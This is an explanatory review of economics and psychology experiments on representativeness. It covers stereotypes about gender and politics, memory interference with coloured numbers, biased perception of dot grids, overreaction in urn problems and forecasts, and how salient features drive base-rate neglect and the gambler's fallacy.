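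People's beliefs about each side also depended on the other side's position. On issues where liberals' average position was one point more conservative, people placed conservatives 0.58 points further to the left, holding conservatives' true position constant.

In the best-fitting version of the model, people remember the four or five most distinctive positions and forget the rest. The scales had only six or seven positions, so people were forgetting just a few of the least distinctive ones rather than thinking only of extremists.

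### Confidence in mathematics and Disney films

In *Beliefs about Gender* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2019), 1,056 people at three American universities answered multiple-choice questions in some of 12 categories, including mathematics, cars, cooking and Disney films. They then estimated how likely they were to have answered correctly, and did the same for a randomly chosen partner. Men scored about six percentage points higher in mathematics, and women scored about 11 points higher on Disney films.

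Bordalo and colleagues had to separate stereotypes from another error. People of both sexes overestimated their scores on hard questions and slightly underestimated them on easy ones. A category in which men do better is, on average, harder for women, so this error makes women overconfident in exactly the categories where a stereotype should make them less confident. The researchers therefore estimated both effects at once:

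believed chance of being right = c + ω × true chance + θσ × (own gender's average score − other gender's average score)

The first two terms represent the error about difficulty. The last term describes the stereotype and is approximately what the θ formula gives when the gap between the groups is small. Its extra factor, σ (sigma), stands for how much people have gender in mind.

The table shows how beliefs change, in percentage points, when men have a five-point advantage in a category instead of none. Each range covers two ways of asking, about single questions and about the total score out of ten.

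| | Beliefs about women | Beliefs about men |
|---|---|---|
| Own ability | −2.2 to −2.5 | −0.2 to +1.1 |
| Partner's ability | −0.7 to −2.4 | +0.1 to +2.3 |

The effects on beliefs about women are consistent, but those on beliefs about men are not, and they disappear when the questions are about single answers. This is a weakness, because nothing in the model implies that stereotypes should affect beliefs about only one sex.

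Stereotypes are hard to see in the raw data because a woman can be overconfident even when a stereotype lowers her confidence. Suppose she has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. Based on the single-question estimates, she would put her chance at about 60% in a neutral category and 58% in one where men have a five-point advantage.

Some participants learned their partner's gender from a photograph or by hearing the partner say "here". If this made people think more about gender, their beliefs about themselves should have become more stereotyped. The results were in that direction, but the effect was small. Moving from a neutral category to one like mathematics lowered women's estimates by 2.4 points with a female partner and 2.9 with a male one.

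In a later task, each pair had to submit one answer, and each partner chose how strongly to put their own forward. When only one partner had the right answer, pairs submitted it 69% of the time if they knew each other's gender and 71% of the time otherwise. Knowing a partner's gender should have helped, since it carries some information about who is likely to be right.

### Aren't many stereotypes accurate?

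The psychologist Lee Jussim and colleagues call the accuracy of stereotypes one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that many studies have found roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender. Other studies have found that people exaggerate or underestimate the true differences. For age and politics, the evidence for exaggeration is clearer.

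Part of their reply is that the model allows for accurate stereotypes. People who think of the Dutch as tall or the Swedes as blond picture a type that is both distinctive and common. People can also be right about which groups differ, and in which direction, but wrong about how much. In *Beliefs about Gender*, participants rated which gender knows more about each category, and their ratings correlated at 0.92 with the true gaps in scores. The participants ordered the categories well, but the correlation would be just as high if they thought every gap was twice its real size.

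In the same experiments, the gap between men's and women's confidence was often close to the true gap in their scores, so a simple comparison would have found that people were fairly accurate. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel out, with stereotypes widening the believed gap and the error about difficulty narrowing it. Their explanation assumes that the two errors work independently, but it means that people can be roughly accurate even when a stereotype is distorting their beliefs.

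The model implies that people exaggerate differences whenever ratios rise or fall steadily, so the studies in which people underestimated real differences are harder to reconcile with it. Bordalo and colleagues say that representativeness is only one of the things that affect recall. This is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute with survey data alone.

### Blue words and orange numbers

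The model of stereotypes assumes that distinctive types come to mind first. In *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues try to explain why with two ideas from memory research. One is that a cue brings to mind whatever is most similar to it. The other is *interference*, in which some memories make others harder to recall.

On their account, red hair is similar to "Irish" if many people are both Irish and red-haired, and if few people elsewhere have red hair. Most of the Irish have dark hair, but so do most Spaniards and Italians, who come to mind too and make dark-haired Irish people harder to recall. In a simple version of the model, the strength with which a hypothesis *h* comes to mind, given the data *d*, is:

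strength of h = [k + P(h and d)]^a / [k + P(h and not d)]^b

A person's judged probability of *h* is the strength of *h* divided by the total strength of all the hypotheses. Strength is itself a fraction. Its numerator reflects how often *h* and *d* occur together, and its denominator reflects interference from cases where *h* occurs without *d*. The constant *k* limits the denominator's effect when there are no such cases. If *b* is 0, the comparison group makes no difference. If *k* is 0, *a* is 1 + θ and *b* is θ, the result is the θ formula from *Stereotypes*.

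To test for interference, the researchers showed 790 people in Cologne and Milan a series of 50 images. Everyone saw 10 orange numbers and 15 blue numbers. The other 25 images were grey shapes for half the participants and blue words for the rest. Participants then said which colour a randomly chosen number was likely to be, gave the probability that it was orange, and recalled how many numbers of each colour they had seen.

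The correct probability of orange was 40% for everyone. With grey shapes, 31% of people wrongly said the number was more likely to be orange. With blue words, 52% did. The median estimate of the probability of orange rose from 43% to 50%.

In another study, the researchers replaced some of the blue words with orange ones, which should interfere with memories of orange numbers instead. Among 1,738 people online, the share who said orange was more likely fell from 54% with no orange words to 31% with 22. Most of the fall came between 10 and 22 orange words. The results for 1, 3, 6 and 10 were too close to tell apart, so the experiment is better evidence that orange words lower the share than of exactly how the share changes as more are added.

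Attention could also explain these results. Among many blue words, the orange numbers stood out, so participants may have paid more attention to them as they appeared. The same could be true of the T-shirts. To address this, the researchers showed everyone the same images and changed only the question. All ten orange numbers were now large, all 15 blue numbers were small, and the 25 words were blue and large. The orange numbers and the large numbers were therefore the same ten.

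When asked about colour, 40% of people said that a randomly chosen number was more likely to be orange, but when asked about size, only 17% said that it was more likely to be large. Blue words compete with blue numbers for recall when the question is about colour, and large words compete with large numbers when it is about size. Since nobody knew which question was coming, the difference must have arisen when people searched their memories, not when they looked at the images.

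This is the most convincing of the experiments, because it is hard to explain otherwise why the same ten numbers seemed rarer under one name than under another. It also used abstract images that nobody had prejudices about. Outside the laboratory, however, people encounter distinctive examples in newspapers and conversation far more often than ordinary ones, which may strengthen stereotypes such as the red-haired Irish. The experiments do not show how much of any real stereotype comes from interference and how much from this repetition.

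### The members that both groups share

In these models, people who stereotype a group do take the comparison group into account. Someone who pictures Floridians as elderly must have some sense that old people are less common elsewhere, and the blue words could not have affected anyone who had forgotten them.

People forget the members of a group that look like the comparison group. In the first experiment on numbers and words, the blue words did not change the median number of orange numbers people recalled, but they lowered the median for blue numbers by two. Orange seemed more common because people had forgotten some of the blue numbers.

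The stereotype of Floridians as elderly leaves out most of the state's population. By the figures in the table, if we paired 100 Floridians with 100 Americans, about 95 of the Floridians could be matched with someone in the same age bracket. Nearly all of the rest are 65 or over, and the stereotype comes from them.

This mistake differs from the one in the green ball problem, where some people never considered what was in urn B and could be helped by being told. Information about the comparison group may not weaken a stereotype, and may even strengthen it, as learning a partner's gender seems to have done. Reminding people what the two groups have in common would address the mistake more directly.

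### From groups to probabilities in general

In *Memory and Probability*, Bordalo and colleagues extend the same two principles, similarity and interference, to probability judgments of all kinds, such as whether a risk will materialise. People estimate a probability by retrieving relevant experiences, so the estimate depends on how easily those experiences come to mind. That ease depends on the event's description as well as its frequency.

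This helps with the old puzzle of why people overestimate some unlikely events and completely neglect others. According to Bordalo and colleagues, people overestimate an unlikely event when the question mentions it, because the description works as a cue, and neglect it when nothing brings it to mind. Gennaioli and Shleifer explained the flood problem in much the same way.

The theory also covers the *availability heuristic*, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Kahneman and Tversky treated availability and representativeness as separate shortcuts, but in this theory both come from the same process of recall. Bordalo and colleagues report experiments that support the theory's new predictions about how the content of a hypothesis affects its judged probability. If they are right, representativeness is one of the patterns that selective memory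 produces, rather than a basic cause of these errors.

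## Does representativeness change how people read new evidence?

A hiring manager comparing applicants from an elite college and a lower-ranked one can go wrong in two ways. The manager may think that the gap between the colleges' graduates is larger than it is, which is a stereotype of the kind that the θ formula describes. Or the manager may know the true gap but misread the CV on the desk, and see more skill in it because it comes from the elite college. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, call this misreading *representative signal distortion*. ("Signal" is the economists' word for a piece of evidence about something that a person cannot observe directly.)

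Both errors lead the manager to overrate elite applicants, so they are hard to tell apart outside a laboratory. Some difference in ratings is also justified, because a CV is imperfect evidence and an accurate estimate should give some weight to the average quality of each college's graduates. Esponda and colleagues needed a task that could separate the two errors from each other and from this justified difference.

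### Guessing the number of dots

In each of 75 rounds, participants estimated an imaginary person's "value", a number from 0 to 100. The person belonged either to the orange group, whose values averaged 60, or to the green group, whose values averaged 40. Values in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Participants had to pass a test on both curves before they could start, and the curves stayed on the screen throughout, which left little room for false beliefs about the groups.

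Participants first learned the person's group. They then saw a grid of 100 dots for a quarter of a second. The number of black dots was the person's value, but the grid appeared too briefly to count them, so participants got only a rough impression. They entered an estimate and then saw the true value. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $20.

The table shows the average error in the second half of the experiment, by which time participants had plenty of practice. It also covers three variations on the task, each with different participants.

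| Version | Participants | Average error, green | Average error, orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group first, then dots | 57 | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Dots first, then group | 62 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Only one group throughout | 61 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Group never revealed | 61 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Only the errors in the top row differ reliably from zero. Participants in that row undervalued green people and overvalued orange people, creating a gap of about 3.6 points that the evidence did not justify.

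Base-rate neglect cannot explain this gap. Participants gave the group averages a weight of about 0.18, when the best weight, given how rough their impressions were, was about 0.44. But they underweighted the averages to a similar degree in all four versions. And if their impressions of the dots had been right on average, those for orange people would have averaged 60, the same as the group, and no weighting of the two could have produced an average estimate above 60. Esponda and colleagues calculate from the estimates that participants saw about 2.2 black dots too many when the person was orange and 2.2 too few when the person was green.

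Alternatively, participants may have had exaggerated beliefs about the groups. Because they gave the group averages so little weight, those beliefs would have to be very wrong, putting the orange group's average at about 72 and the green group's at about 31, even with the correct curves in front of them.

The version that shows the dots first tests this directly. An exaggerated belief about a group should distort people's estimates whether they learn the group before the dots or three seconds after them, but knowing the group can change how they see the dots only if they learn it beforehand. When the dots came first, the bias over all 75 rounds was much smaller than in the main version but still present, and it almost disappeared with practice. A distorted memory of the dots or of the groups may have contributed to the bias in the early rounds.

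### Why the bias needs two groups

Some participants saw members of only one group in all 75 rounds and never learned that there was another. They knew as much about the group they saw as participants in the main version did, and their bias was indistinguishable from zero.

Participants who expected high numbers saw extra dots only when they also knew that another group had lower numbers. Ordinary confirmation bias doesn't easily explain this, because participants expected the same of their own group whether or not they knew about another. The result fits the diagnostic sense of representativeness, which depends on a comparison. Leaving out a case usually causes errors, as when people leave out urn B in the green ball problem, but here people did better when they had never heard of the other group.

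Two other explanations for the difference are less convincing. The first is that estimating for one group was easier and participants' impressions of the dots became less noisy. Less noise means less distortion in the model of Esponda and colleagues, but by their formula it would have reduced the error only from 2.2 dots to between 1.6 and 1.8. The second is that a grid might look fuller after a run of emptier ones. But participants who never learned anyone's group saw the same mixture of grids and were not biased.

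A stricter test would keep the orange group and replace the green one with a group that averages 80. If the contrast causes the error, people should then underestimate the number of dots for orange people. None of the four versions did this, although the experiment with coloured T-shirts did something similar for beliefs about groups.

By the published estimates, participants' guesses for an orange person and a green person with the same true value differed by about seven points. About half of that gap came from using the group averages, and the other half from misreading the dots. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would have put the two people about nine points apart. A researcher who looked only at the total gap could therefore conclude that participants were close to rational, when they relied too little on the averages and made up much of the shortfall by misreading the dots.

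Showing the dots first roughly halved the gap without making the estimates less accurate. An employer could similarly have assessors judge a work sample before learning who produced it. Restricting each assessor to one group is less promising, since assessors already know that other groups exist. Esponda and colleagues cite a study by Bohnet and colleagues in which people relied more on stereotypes when they evaluated job candidates separately than when they compared them.

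### Comparing today with yesterday

The comparison group can be an earlier view of the future instead of a group of people. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017) apply the θ formula to forecasts by comparing how the future looks after some news with how it looked before. People give too much weight to the outcomes that the news has made more likely. In *The social value of overreaction to information* (2024), traders judge a signal against one that would have exactly matched their expectations.

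Suppose that the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, and that the news moves the centre of the curve without changing its width. Multiplying the new curve by its ratio to the old one, raised to the power θ, gives another bell curve of the same width. Its centre is the *diagnostic expectation*:

diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − previous rational forecast)

Suppose the evidence so far suggests that a firm's profits will grow by 2% a year. Good news then raises the rational forecast to 5%. If θ is 0.6, investors expect 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.8%. If there is no further news by the next quarter, the rational forecast is still 5% and the latest revision is zero, so investors' forecast drops back to 5% although nothing bad has happened. If mildly bad news then lowers the rational forecast to 4%, investors expect only 3.4%.

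Bordalo and colleagues use this pattern to explain why lenders neglect risk in good times and why credit markets later reverse predictably. In *Real Credit Cycles* (2026), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues set θ using the forecast errors of managers at listed American firms.

Like stereotypes, these forecasts contain a kernel of truth, because people revise them in the right direction. But they revise them too far whenever θ is above zero. The formula therefore cannot explain the conservatism Edwards found.

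### Narrowing and noise

*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) combines representativeness with a factor that has the opposite effect. In the experiments, a computer selected a bag of red and blue balls and drew one ball from it, and participants gave the probability that the ball had come from each bag.

In their model, people first focus on the bags most representative of the ball. After a red ball, these are the bags with the most red balls. The model represents this by raising each likelihood to the power 1 + θ before applying Bayes' rule. Someone with a θ of 1 would treat one red ball as if it were two.

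People then process this narrowed problem imprecisely. Unsure of their own calculation, they drift towards giving every bag the same probability:

final answer = λ × (answer after narrowing) + (1 − λ) × (equal share for each bag)

If λ (lambda) is 1, there is no drift. Across their experiments, Ba and colleagues estimated θ at 0.85 and λ at 0.70. The table applies these estimates to five bags that were equally likely before a red ball was drawn.

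| Red balls in the bag | Correct probability | After narrowing | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 36% | 47% | 39% |
| 70 of 100 | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| 50 of 100 | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| 30 of 100 | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| 10 of 100 | 4% | 1% | 7% |

The final answers are too high for the most and least representative bags and too low for those in between. Participants' average answers showed the same pattern. Narrowing alone would have made the answer for the least representative bag too low, and noise alone would have made the answer for the most representative bag too low, so the pattern is good evidence that both affect people's answers.

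### More bags and weaker signals

Ba and colleagues recruited 3,856 people and randomly assigned them to problems with two, three, four, five or 11 bags. They measured each person's reaction by comparing how far their expected share of red balls in the selected bag moved with how far it should have moved. In the table above, for example, that share should rise from 50% to 66%.

People underreacted in nearly every problem with two equally likely bags, as they had in Edwards's time, but overreacted with three bags. They overreacted more with five bags than with four, and most with 11, although the 11-bag problems also had a different range of bags.

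The number of possible answers affected forecasts too. Participants saw how much a firm's share price had grown in one month and predicted its growth in the next. Those who gave a probability for each of 11 possible figures mostly overreacted. Others, given the same information, divided the possibilities into only two ranges and mostly underreacted.

People also overreacted more when the ball was weaker evidence. In the five-bag problems, when Ba and colleagues raised the share of the majority colour in the two most extreme bags from 60% to 90%, overreaction fell by 0.56. On this scale, 1 means moving twice as far as the evidence warranted. Even with two bags, people overreacted slightly (by 0.08) when the split was 51 to 49. Strong evidence leaves less room to exaggerate because the correct answer is already close to certainty, while noise still pulls people back towards treating the bags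 as equally likely.

Surprising evidence had a similar effect. When one of two bags was 70% likely to be chosen, people underreacted to balls that pointed to that bag and overreacted to weak evidence for the other. After a ball that pointed to the likelier bag, nearly 30% of answers moved in the wrong direction, almost three times the usual rate. Noise can explain this. If 60% of the balls are red in the likelier bag and 40% in the other, a red ball should raise the likelier bag's probability from 70% to 78%. Someone who drifts 30% of the way back towards an even split will say 69%, which is lower than the starting 70%.

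The model does not always imply overreaction when there are several bags. In another experiment with three bags, the balls came in three colours, each most representative of a different bag. People always overestimated the probability of the representative bag. But when that bag had the middle share of red balls, their expectations moved too little overall.

### Does attention cause the overreaction?

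To see where people's attention went, Ba and colleagues made participants click on a bag before entering its probability. With five bags in random order, people clicked first on the most representative bag about three times as often as on any other. Those who did this overreacted more. Overreaction also rose overall, which suggests that the extra clicking used up some attention. The estimate of θ rose from 0.99 to 1.26, while λ hardly changed.

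The researchers then hid the contents of each bag until participants clicked on it. First clicks were spread evenly over the five bags, and people gave too much probability to whichever bag they opened first. Because that first choice was random, this is strong evidence that attending to a possibility raises its judged probability. Overall, people underreacted. In a follow-up, *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025) again removed the cues that draw attention to particular possibilities. People underreacted in both simple and complex problems, and more so in the complex ones. More possibilities therefore lead to overreaction only when something directs people's attention to the extreme ones.

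The model fits less well when θ and λ have the same values in every problem. Suppose two bags are equally likely, one with 70 red balls and the other with 30. The overall estimates imply that, after seeing a red ball, people will put the probability of the mostly red bag at 73%. The correct answer is 70%, so the model predicts a slight overreaction, but people nearly always underreacted in problems of this type. Noise alone explains almost all the predictable variation in the two-bag answers. With more bags, it explains only 36%, compared with 92% for noise and narrowing together. As Ba and colleagues expected, narrowing may hardly happen with fewer than three possibilities, but a constant θ does not capture this.

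The clicks also don't show whether people were drawn to the most representative bag or the most probable one, because the five bags were equally likely before the draw, which made these the same bag. In some of the three-bag problems, the middle bag, with equal numbers of red and blue balls, had a 50% chance of selection and each of the others had 25%. The middle bag was then still the most probable after any draw, so people who focused on the most probable bag should have underreacted. Participants instead overreacted even more than when the three bags were equally likely, which favours representativeness.

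But "representative" may mean less here than in the dot experiment, because after a red ball is drawn, the bag with the most red balls has both the highest likelihood and the highest diagnosticity. People would therefore favour that bag whether or not they compared it with the others. Ba and colleagues show that people exaggerate how likely the best-fitting possibility is. Esponda and colleagues removed the comparison, so their experiment is better evidence that comparing can cause the error.

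## How do salient features decide which error a person makes?

Memory failure can't explain why people get the green ball problem wrong, because every number they need is in front of them. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo and colleagues attribute these errors to attention. A person notices some features of the problem, overlooks others, and then reasons correctly from the ones they noticed. A *feature* is any property we can use to describe an event, such as the colour of a ball or the share of heads in a series of coin flips. The simplified problem that the person solves is their *mental representation*.

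### One problem in two wordings

In April 2023, Bordalo and colleagues gave the green ball problem to people online, who earned a bonus if they came within five percentage points of the correct answer. The average answer was 52%, a little below the correct 57%, but hardly anyone gave that average answer. The answers clustered at 25% (the base rate of urn A), 80% (the likelihood of a green ball from urn A), and 50%.

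Other participants read the taxicab problem with the same numbers. In this problem, 25% of the cabs were Green and 75% were Blue, and a witness who identified each colour correctly 80% of the time said that the cab in the accident was green. The correct probability that the cab was Green is again 57%.

Many more people now answered around 80%, the cluster at 50% almost disappeared, and the average rose above 57%, so changing only the wording turned average underreaction into average overreaction. Psychologists had long used urn problems to show that people underreact to evidence and taxicab problems to show that they overreact, but apparently nobody had compared the two using the same numbers.

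The same person can make different errors in different problems. When participants answered several problems, those who gave the base rate in one urn problem tended to give it again in a similar one, but many of them switched to the likelihood in a problem about taxicabs. Nearly all of the shift came from people moving from one cluster of answers to another.

Answers about coin flips changed in a similar way. Participants were told that 100 series of fair coin flips had each produced one of two results, and guessed how many had produced each. When the two results were HH and TH, 54.8% of people correctly guessed 50 of each, but only 40.7% did when the results were HHHHHH and THTHHT. The average guess for the number of all-heads series fell from 47 to 35.

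Bordalo and colleagues compare their participants to people looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Everyone sees one animal or the other, not a blend. Likewise, few participants blended the base rate with the likelihood. If everyone had combined the two numbers but given one somewhat too much weight, most answers would have fallen between 25% and 80%, away from both.

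### From features to an answer

Some features correspond to numbers stated in the problem, such as which urn the computer selects in the green ball problem and which colour it draws from that urn. Bordalo and colleagues add whether the ball *matches* its urn, a feature that is not in the standard wording. A green ball matches urn A, which is mostly green, but not urn B. In the coin problem, the stated features are the individual flips, and the added feature is the share of heads.

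In the model, a person attends to some features and ignores the rest. They then work out how probable each hypothesis is when described by those features alone, which Bordalo and colleagues call simulating the hypothesis. Finally, they normalise by dividing the result for the hypothesis in question by the sum of the results for both. The table applies these steps to the green ball.

| Features attended to | Result for urn A | Result for urn B | Answer for A | Contrast |
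|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn selection and colour | 0.20 | 0.15 | 57% | 0.14 |
| Urn selection only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Colour only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Match only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The feature a person attends to determines which wrong question they answer, though they answer it correctly. Someone who attends only to the selection of the urn answers "Which urn did the computer choose?" Someone who attends only to colour answers "Which urn is more likely to give a green ball?" and compares 80% with 20%. Someone who attends to the match makes the same comparison, because balls match their urn 80% of the time, and a green ball is a match if it came from A and a mismatch if it came from B.

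Every cluster in the data matches a value in the column of answers. Across versions of the problem, 68% to 78% of answers fell at or near one of these values. The 2010 model of local thinking could not produce these errors. The new model can, because in it people leave out features of the hypotheses instead of forgetting some of the ways the hypotheses could be true.

### What draws attention

*Salience* is the tendency of a feature to draw attention, and in this model it comes from contrast and prominence. *Contrast* is high when a feature sharply favours one hypothesis over the other:

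contrast = |P₁ − P₂| / (P₁ + P₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the results for the two hypotheses before the person normalises them. *Prominence* depends on how the problem is worded. For example, most shoppers know they will pay sales tax, but they give it more attention when it appears on the price tag. If a person attends to several features, the model averages their prominence.

A person uses the set of features with the highest sum of contrast, prominence and a random amount. The random amount varies from person to person, so people who read the same words end up in different clusters.

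Contrast measures how far the person's answer, P₁/(P₁ + P₂), is from 50:50, on a scale from 0 to 1. In effect, people are drawn to the version of the problem that gives the most one-sided answer. With the green ball, the base rate favours urn B and the colour favours urn A, so someone who uses both gets an answer near 50:50. Its contrast is only 0.14, compared with 0.50 for the base rate alone and 0.60 for the colour alone. Using more of the information also gives the correct method no advantage in prominence, because prominence is an average, not a sum.

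Taken literally, this account would require people to know roughly what answer each version of the problem gives before they choose between them. It is more plausible as a description of a quick impression, in which only some comparisons look lopsided.

### Why a long run of heads misleads people

A person who pays attention to individual flips always gets the coin problem right. HH and TH each have a probability of 1/4, so the answer is 50:50. The contrast is zero for a series of any length.

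A person who attends only to the share of heads compares "all heads" with "half heads". Of the four possible series of two flips, one is all heads and two are half heads, so the person gives HH a probability of 1/3. With six flips, one of the 64 possible series is all heads and 20 are half heads, so the person gives HHHHHH a probability of only 1/21.

| Number of flips | Series that are half heads | Answer for all heads | Contrast of the share of heads |
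|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/7 | 5/7 |
| 6 | 20 | 1/21 | 19/21 |

This is the gambler's fallacy. As the series gets longer, the contrast in the share of heads increases, so more people should commit the fallacy, and those who do should make a larger error. Correct answers fell from 54.8% to 40.7%, consistent with the first prediction. Errors also grew, and more people gave answers near 5% for the longer series. But most errors were smaller than those in the table. Participants who did not answer 50:50 gave the all-heads series about 44% on average with two flips and 25% with six, while the model predicts 33% and 5%. Bordalo and colleagues attribute the variety of answers to limited attention. Someone who can keep only two or four of the six flips in mind would answer 1/3 or 1/7.

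To test the effect of prominence, the researchers asked 1,038 people to compare HHHHHT with HHHHHH. They told 978 others that the first five flips were all heads and asked whether the last was heads or tails. The two questions are logically the same, but the second draws attention to the only flip that matters. In the first group, 54% answered 50:50, compared with 68% in the second.

This is a problem for the theory that people commit the gambler's fallacy because they believe a tail is due after a run of heads. That belief should distort answers at least as much when people are asked about the next flip. But almost a third of people asked that question did not answer 50:50, so some of them may well believe a tail is due.

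Contrast does not rank the coin problems perfectly. Six series of six flips have exactly five heads and only one has six, so the share of heads has a contrast of 5/7 when people compare HHHHHT with HHHHHH. That is more than twice the contrast for TH and HH, yet almost the same percentage of people answered 50:50 in both cases (54% and 54.8%). Prominence could explain this, because HHHHHT and HHHHHH visibly differ in only one flip. The explanation is reasonable, but it shows how easily prominence can be used to explain a result that contrast predicts wrongly.

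### Stronger signals and different words

In the urn problem, Bordalo and colleagues varied the contrast of colour by changing the urns' contents. Urn A had a base rate of 15% throughout. For some people, 70% of the balls in A and 30% of those in B were green, and for others, 90% and 10%. The contrast of colour was therefore 0.4 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, while the contrast of the base rate was 0.7 for both.

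With the stronger signal, the share of people who answered with the likelihood rose from 15.5% to 22.8%, and the share who answered with the base rate fell from 32.8% to 23.4%. The share close to the correct answer was 12.1% with the weaker signal and 9.2% with the stronger one, a difference that could easily be chance. If people used Bayes' rule, or a mildly distorted version of it, a stronger signal would move everyone's answer somewhat further from the base rate. Instead, it seems to have made some people ignore the base rate entirely, while others still ignored the signal.

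The correct answer also changed between these two conditions, from 29% to 61%. In a stricter test, the researchers kept the percentages in each urn the same but changed the number of balls, so that the urns differed more in how many green balls they held. The correct answer stayed the same, but overreaction became more common.

Prominence should explain why people make different errors in the taxicab and urn problems. The standard urn problem lists the contents of urn A and urn B separately and asks which urn the ball came from, so the urns stay prominent throughout. The taxicab problem gives the witness's accuracy as a single number and asks whether the cab was green, as the witness said, which makes the match between the report and the cab's color prominent. The courtroom setting may add to the effect by reminding people of real or fictional trials in which a witness was decisive.

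Bordalo and colleagues tested this by using the taxicab wording in the urn problem. They called the urns the Green Jar and the Blue Jar, and said that a marble matched the colour of its jar about 80% of the time. The ratio of people who gave the likelihood to people who gave the base rate was 0.8 in the standard version and 2.2 with the new wording. These ratios are safer to use than the percentages in the published article, which prints 15.5% and 22.8% both for this test and for the change in signal strength, presumably by mistake. This version had no accident or witness, so wording about matching can produce most of the taxicab effect without them.

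The researchers also tried to weaken the effect in the taxicab problem. They told participants that the court had found the witness "very unreliable" and able to identify each colour "only about 80% of the time", and that "the large majority" of cabs were Blue. More people then gave the base rate and fewer gave the likelihood. This result is less convincing than the experiment with jars, because the new wording changed the description of both numbers at once. A participant could also reasonably take the court's finding as a reason to trust the witness less than 80% accuracy would justify.

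The same idea is another possible explanation for why people use the base rate more when it describes accidents instead of cabs. Tversky and Kahneman thought that an accident rate suggests a cause, whereas Bordalo and colleagues propose that the wording makes the base rate more prominent. The original result fits both explanations.

### Did people's attention change?

The theory would be impossible to refute if any change in answers could be explained by a change in prominence. It therefore needs separate evidence of what people attended to, and Bordalo and colleagues collected three kinds. After answering, participants explained their answer in their own words, and a language model, GPT-3.5, coded which features they mentioned. Participants then picked from a list the features they had attended to. In the coin experiments, some also rated how similar pairs of series were, because HTHTTH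 and HHHHHH should seem less alike to someone who attends to the share of heads.

People's answers were closely related to the features they reported attending to. In the urn and taxicab problems, people who reported attending only to the selection of the urn, or to the equivalent item about cab companies, were about 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. Those who reported attending only to the colour or the match were about 41 points more likely to answer with the likelihood. Those who reported attending to both the urn and the colour were 13 points more likely to be close to the correct answer. In the coin problem, people who reported attending to the share of heads were 17 points more likely to commit the gambler's fallacy.

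These reports also have a weakness, because people gave them after they had answered. Someone who wrote 25% without much thought could then look down the list and pick the item about the chance of selecting each jar because it fitted that answer. Bordalo and colleagues reply that this can't explain why the share of heads and the match also predicted answers, since the standard problems attach no number to either. They add that people's written explanations, which involved no list, predicted their answers too.

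Both replies help, but people can be wrong about how they reached a conclusion even when they describe it freely. Comparing different wordings does not solve this problem, because if a new wording changed people's answers for some other reason, their explanations would probably change too. The similarity ratings are less vulnerable because they came later in the survey and did not ask about probability. People who rated the two series one standard deviation more similar were about eight percentage points less likely to commit the fallacy.

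What people attended to also changed between conditions, though not always clearly. When the wording emphasised the match, the share of people who reported attending only to the match rose from 7.1% to 17.8%, and the share who reported attending to both the urn and the colour fell from 22.1% to 4.0%. The model implies this pattern if features compete with one another. The results for longer coin series were weaker. The percentage of people who mentioned the share of heads in their written explanations rose from 40.8% with two flips to 46.4% with six, which could be chance, and the measure from the list fell slightly.

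Bordalo and colleagues also fitted the model to people's answers without using their reports of attention. Contrast had a clearly positive effect, and the inferred prominence of the match rose and fell with the attention people reported paying to it. So there is good evidence that wording moves people from one error to another, and somewhat less direct evidence that it does so through attention. Ba and colleagues' experiment with hidden bags, where chance decided what people looked at first, supports the idea that attention affects people's answers.

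### Why more evidence can count for less

In the model, a person can also attend to only a limited number of features at once. This limit hardly matters with one ball, but each additional ball adds a feature.

Suppose the computer draws nine balls from the selected urn, returning each one before the next draw, and that five are green and four are blue. As with the poker chips, only the surplus of one green ball counts, so the correct answer is still 57%. When Bordalo and colleagues changed the evidence from one green ball to these nine, the share of people who answered with the base rate rose from 26.5% to 39.8%. In the model, a person who can't keep all nine balls in mind has trouble seeing that more are green than blue. The colour of the balls then loses contrast, and the person focuses on the base rate instead.

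The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had described the general pattern in 1992. People respond to the *strength* of evidence, such as how lopsided a sample is, but are insensitive to its *weight*, such as how large the sample is. Kahneman and Tversky's original theory can partly explain this, since a nearly even mixture of colours does not look much like a draw from either urn. But it does not explain why people would turn to the base rate, because it predicts that they will neglect it.

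A second green ball barely changed people's answers. Two green balls should raise the probability of urn A to 84%, because each one multiplies the odds by four. The average answer was 52.6%, only 1.4 points higher than with one green ball. About three-quarters of people still answered with the base rate, the likelihood of a single green ball, or 50%.

The same limit on attention could explain why people neglect sample size. As a series of coin flips gets longer, "half heads" becomes many times more common than "all heads". Someone who can picture only a few flips will underestimate how quickly the number of balanced series grows, so beyond a certain length their judgements will stop changing.

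To test this, the researchers looked at people who gave higher probabilities to more balanced series. If these people had judged only the probability of each series' share of heads, they would have rated THTH six times as probable as HHHH, because six series of four flips have two heads and only one has four. Their estimates imply a ratio of about 2.4. For a balanced series of six flips compared with HHHHHH, the ratio would have been 20, but their estimates imply about 3.6. The correct ratio is 1 in both cases.

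These people therefore made a weaker form of the error, and it was weaker still for longer series. Limited attention is one possible reason, but a general habit of avoiding extreme answers would also shrink the ratios.

### Representativeness as one feature among several

Kahneman and Tversky described representativeness as the shortcut people use to judge probability. In the feature model, it is something a person may or may not notice. The share of heads captures how much a series resembles the fair coin that produced it, and the match captures how much a ball resembles its urn. People make the errors that Kahneman and Tversky described when one of these features is the most salient, but not when another feature is.

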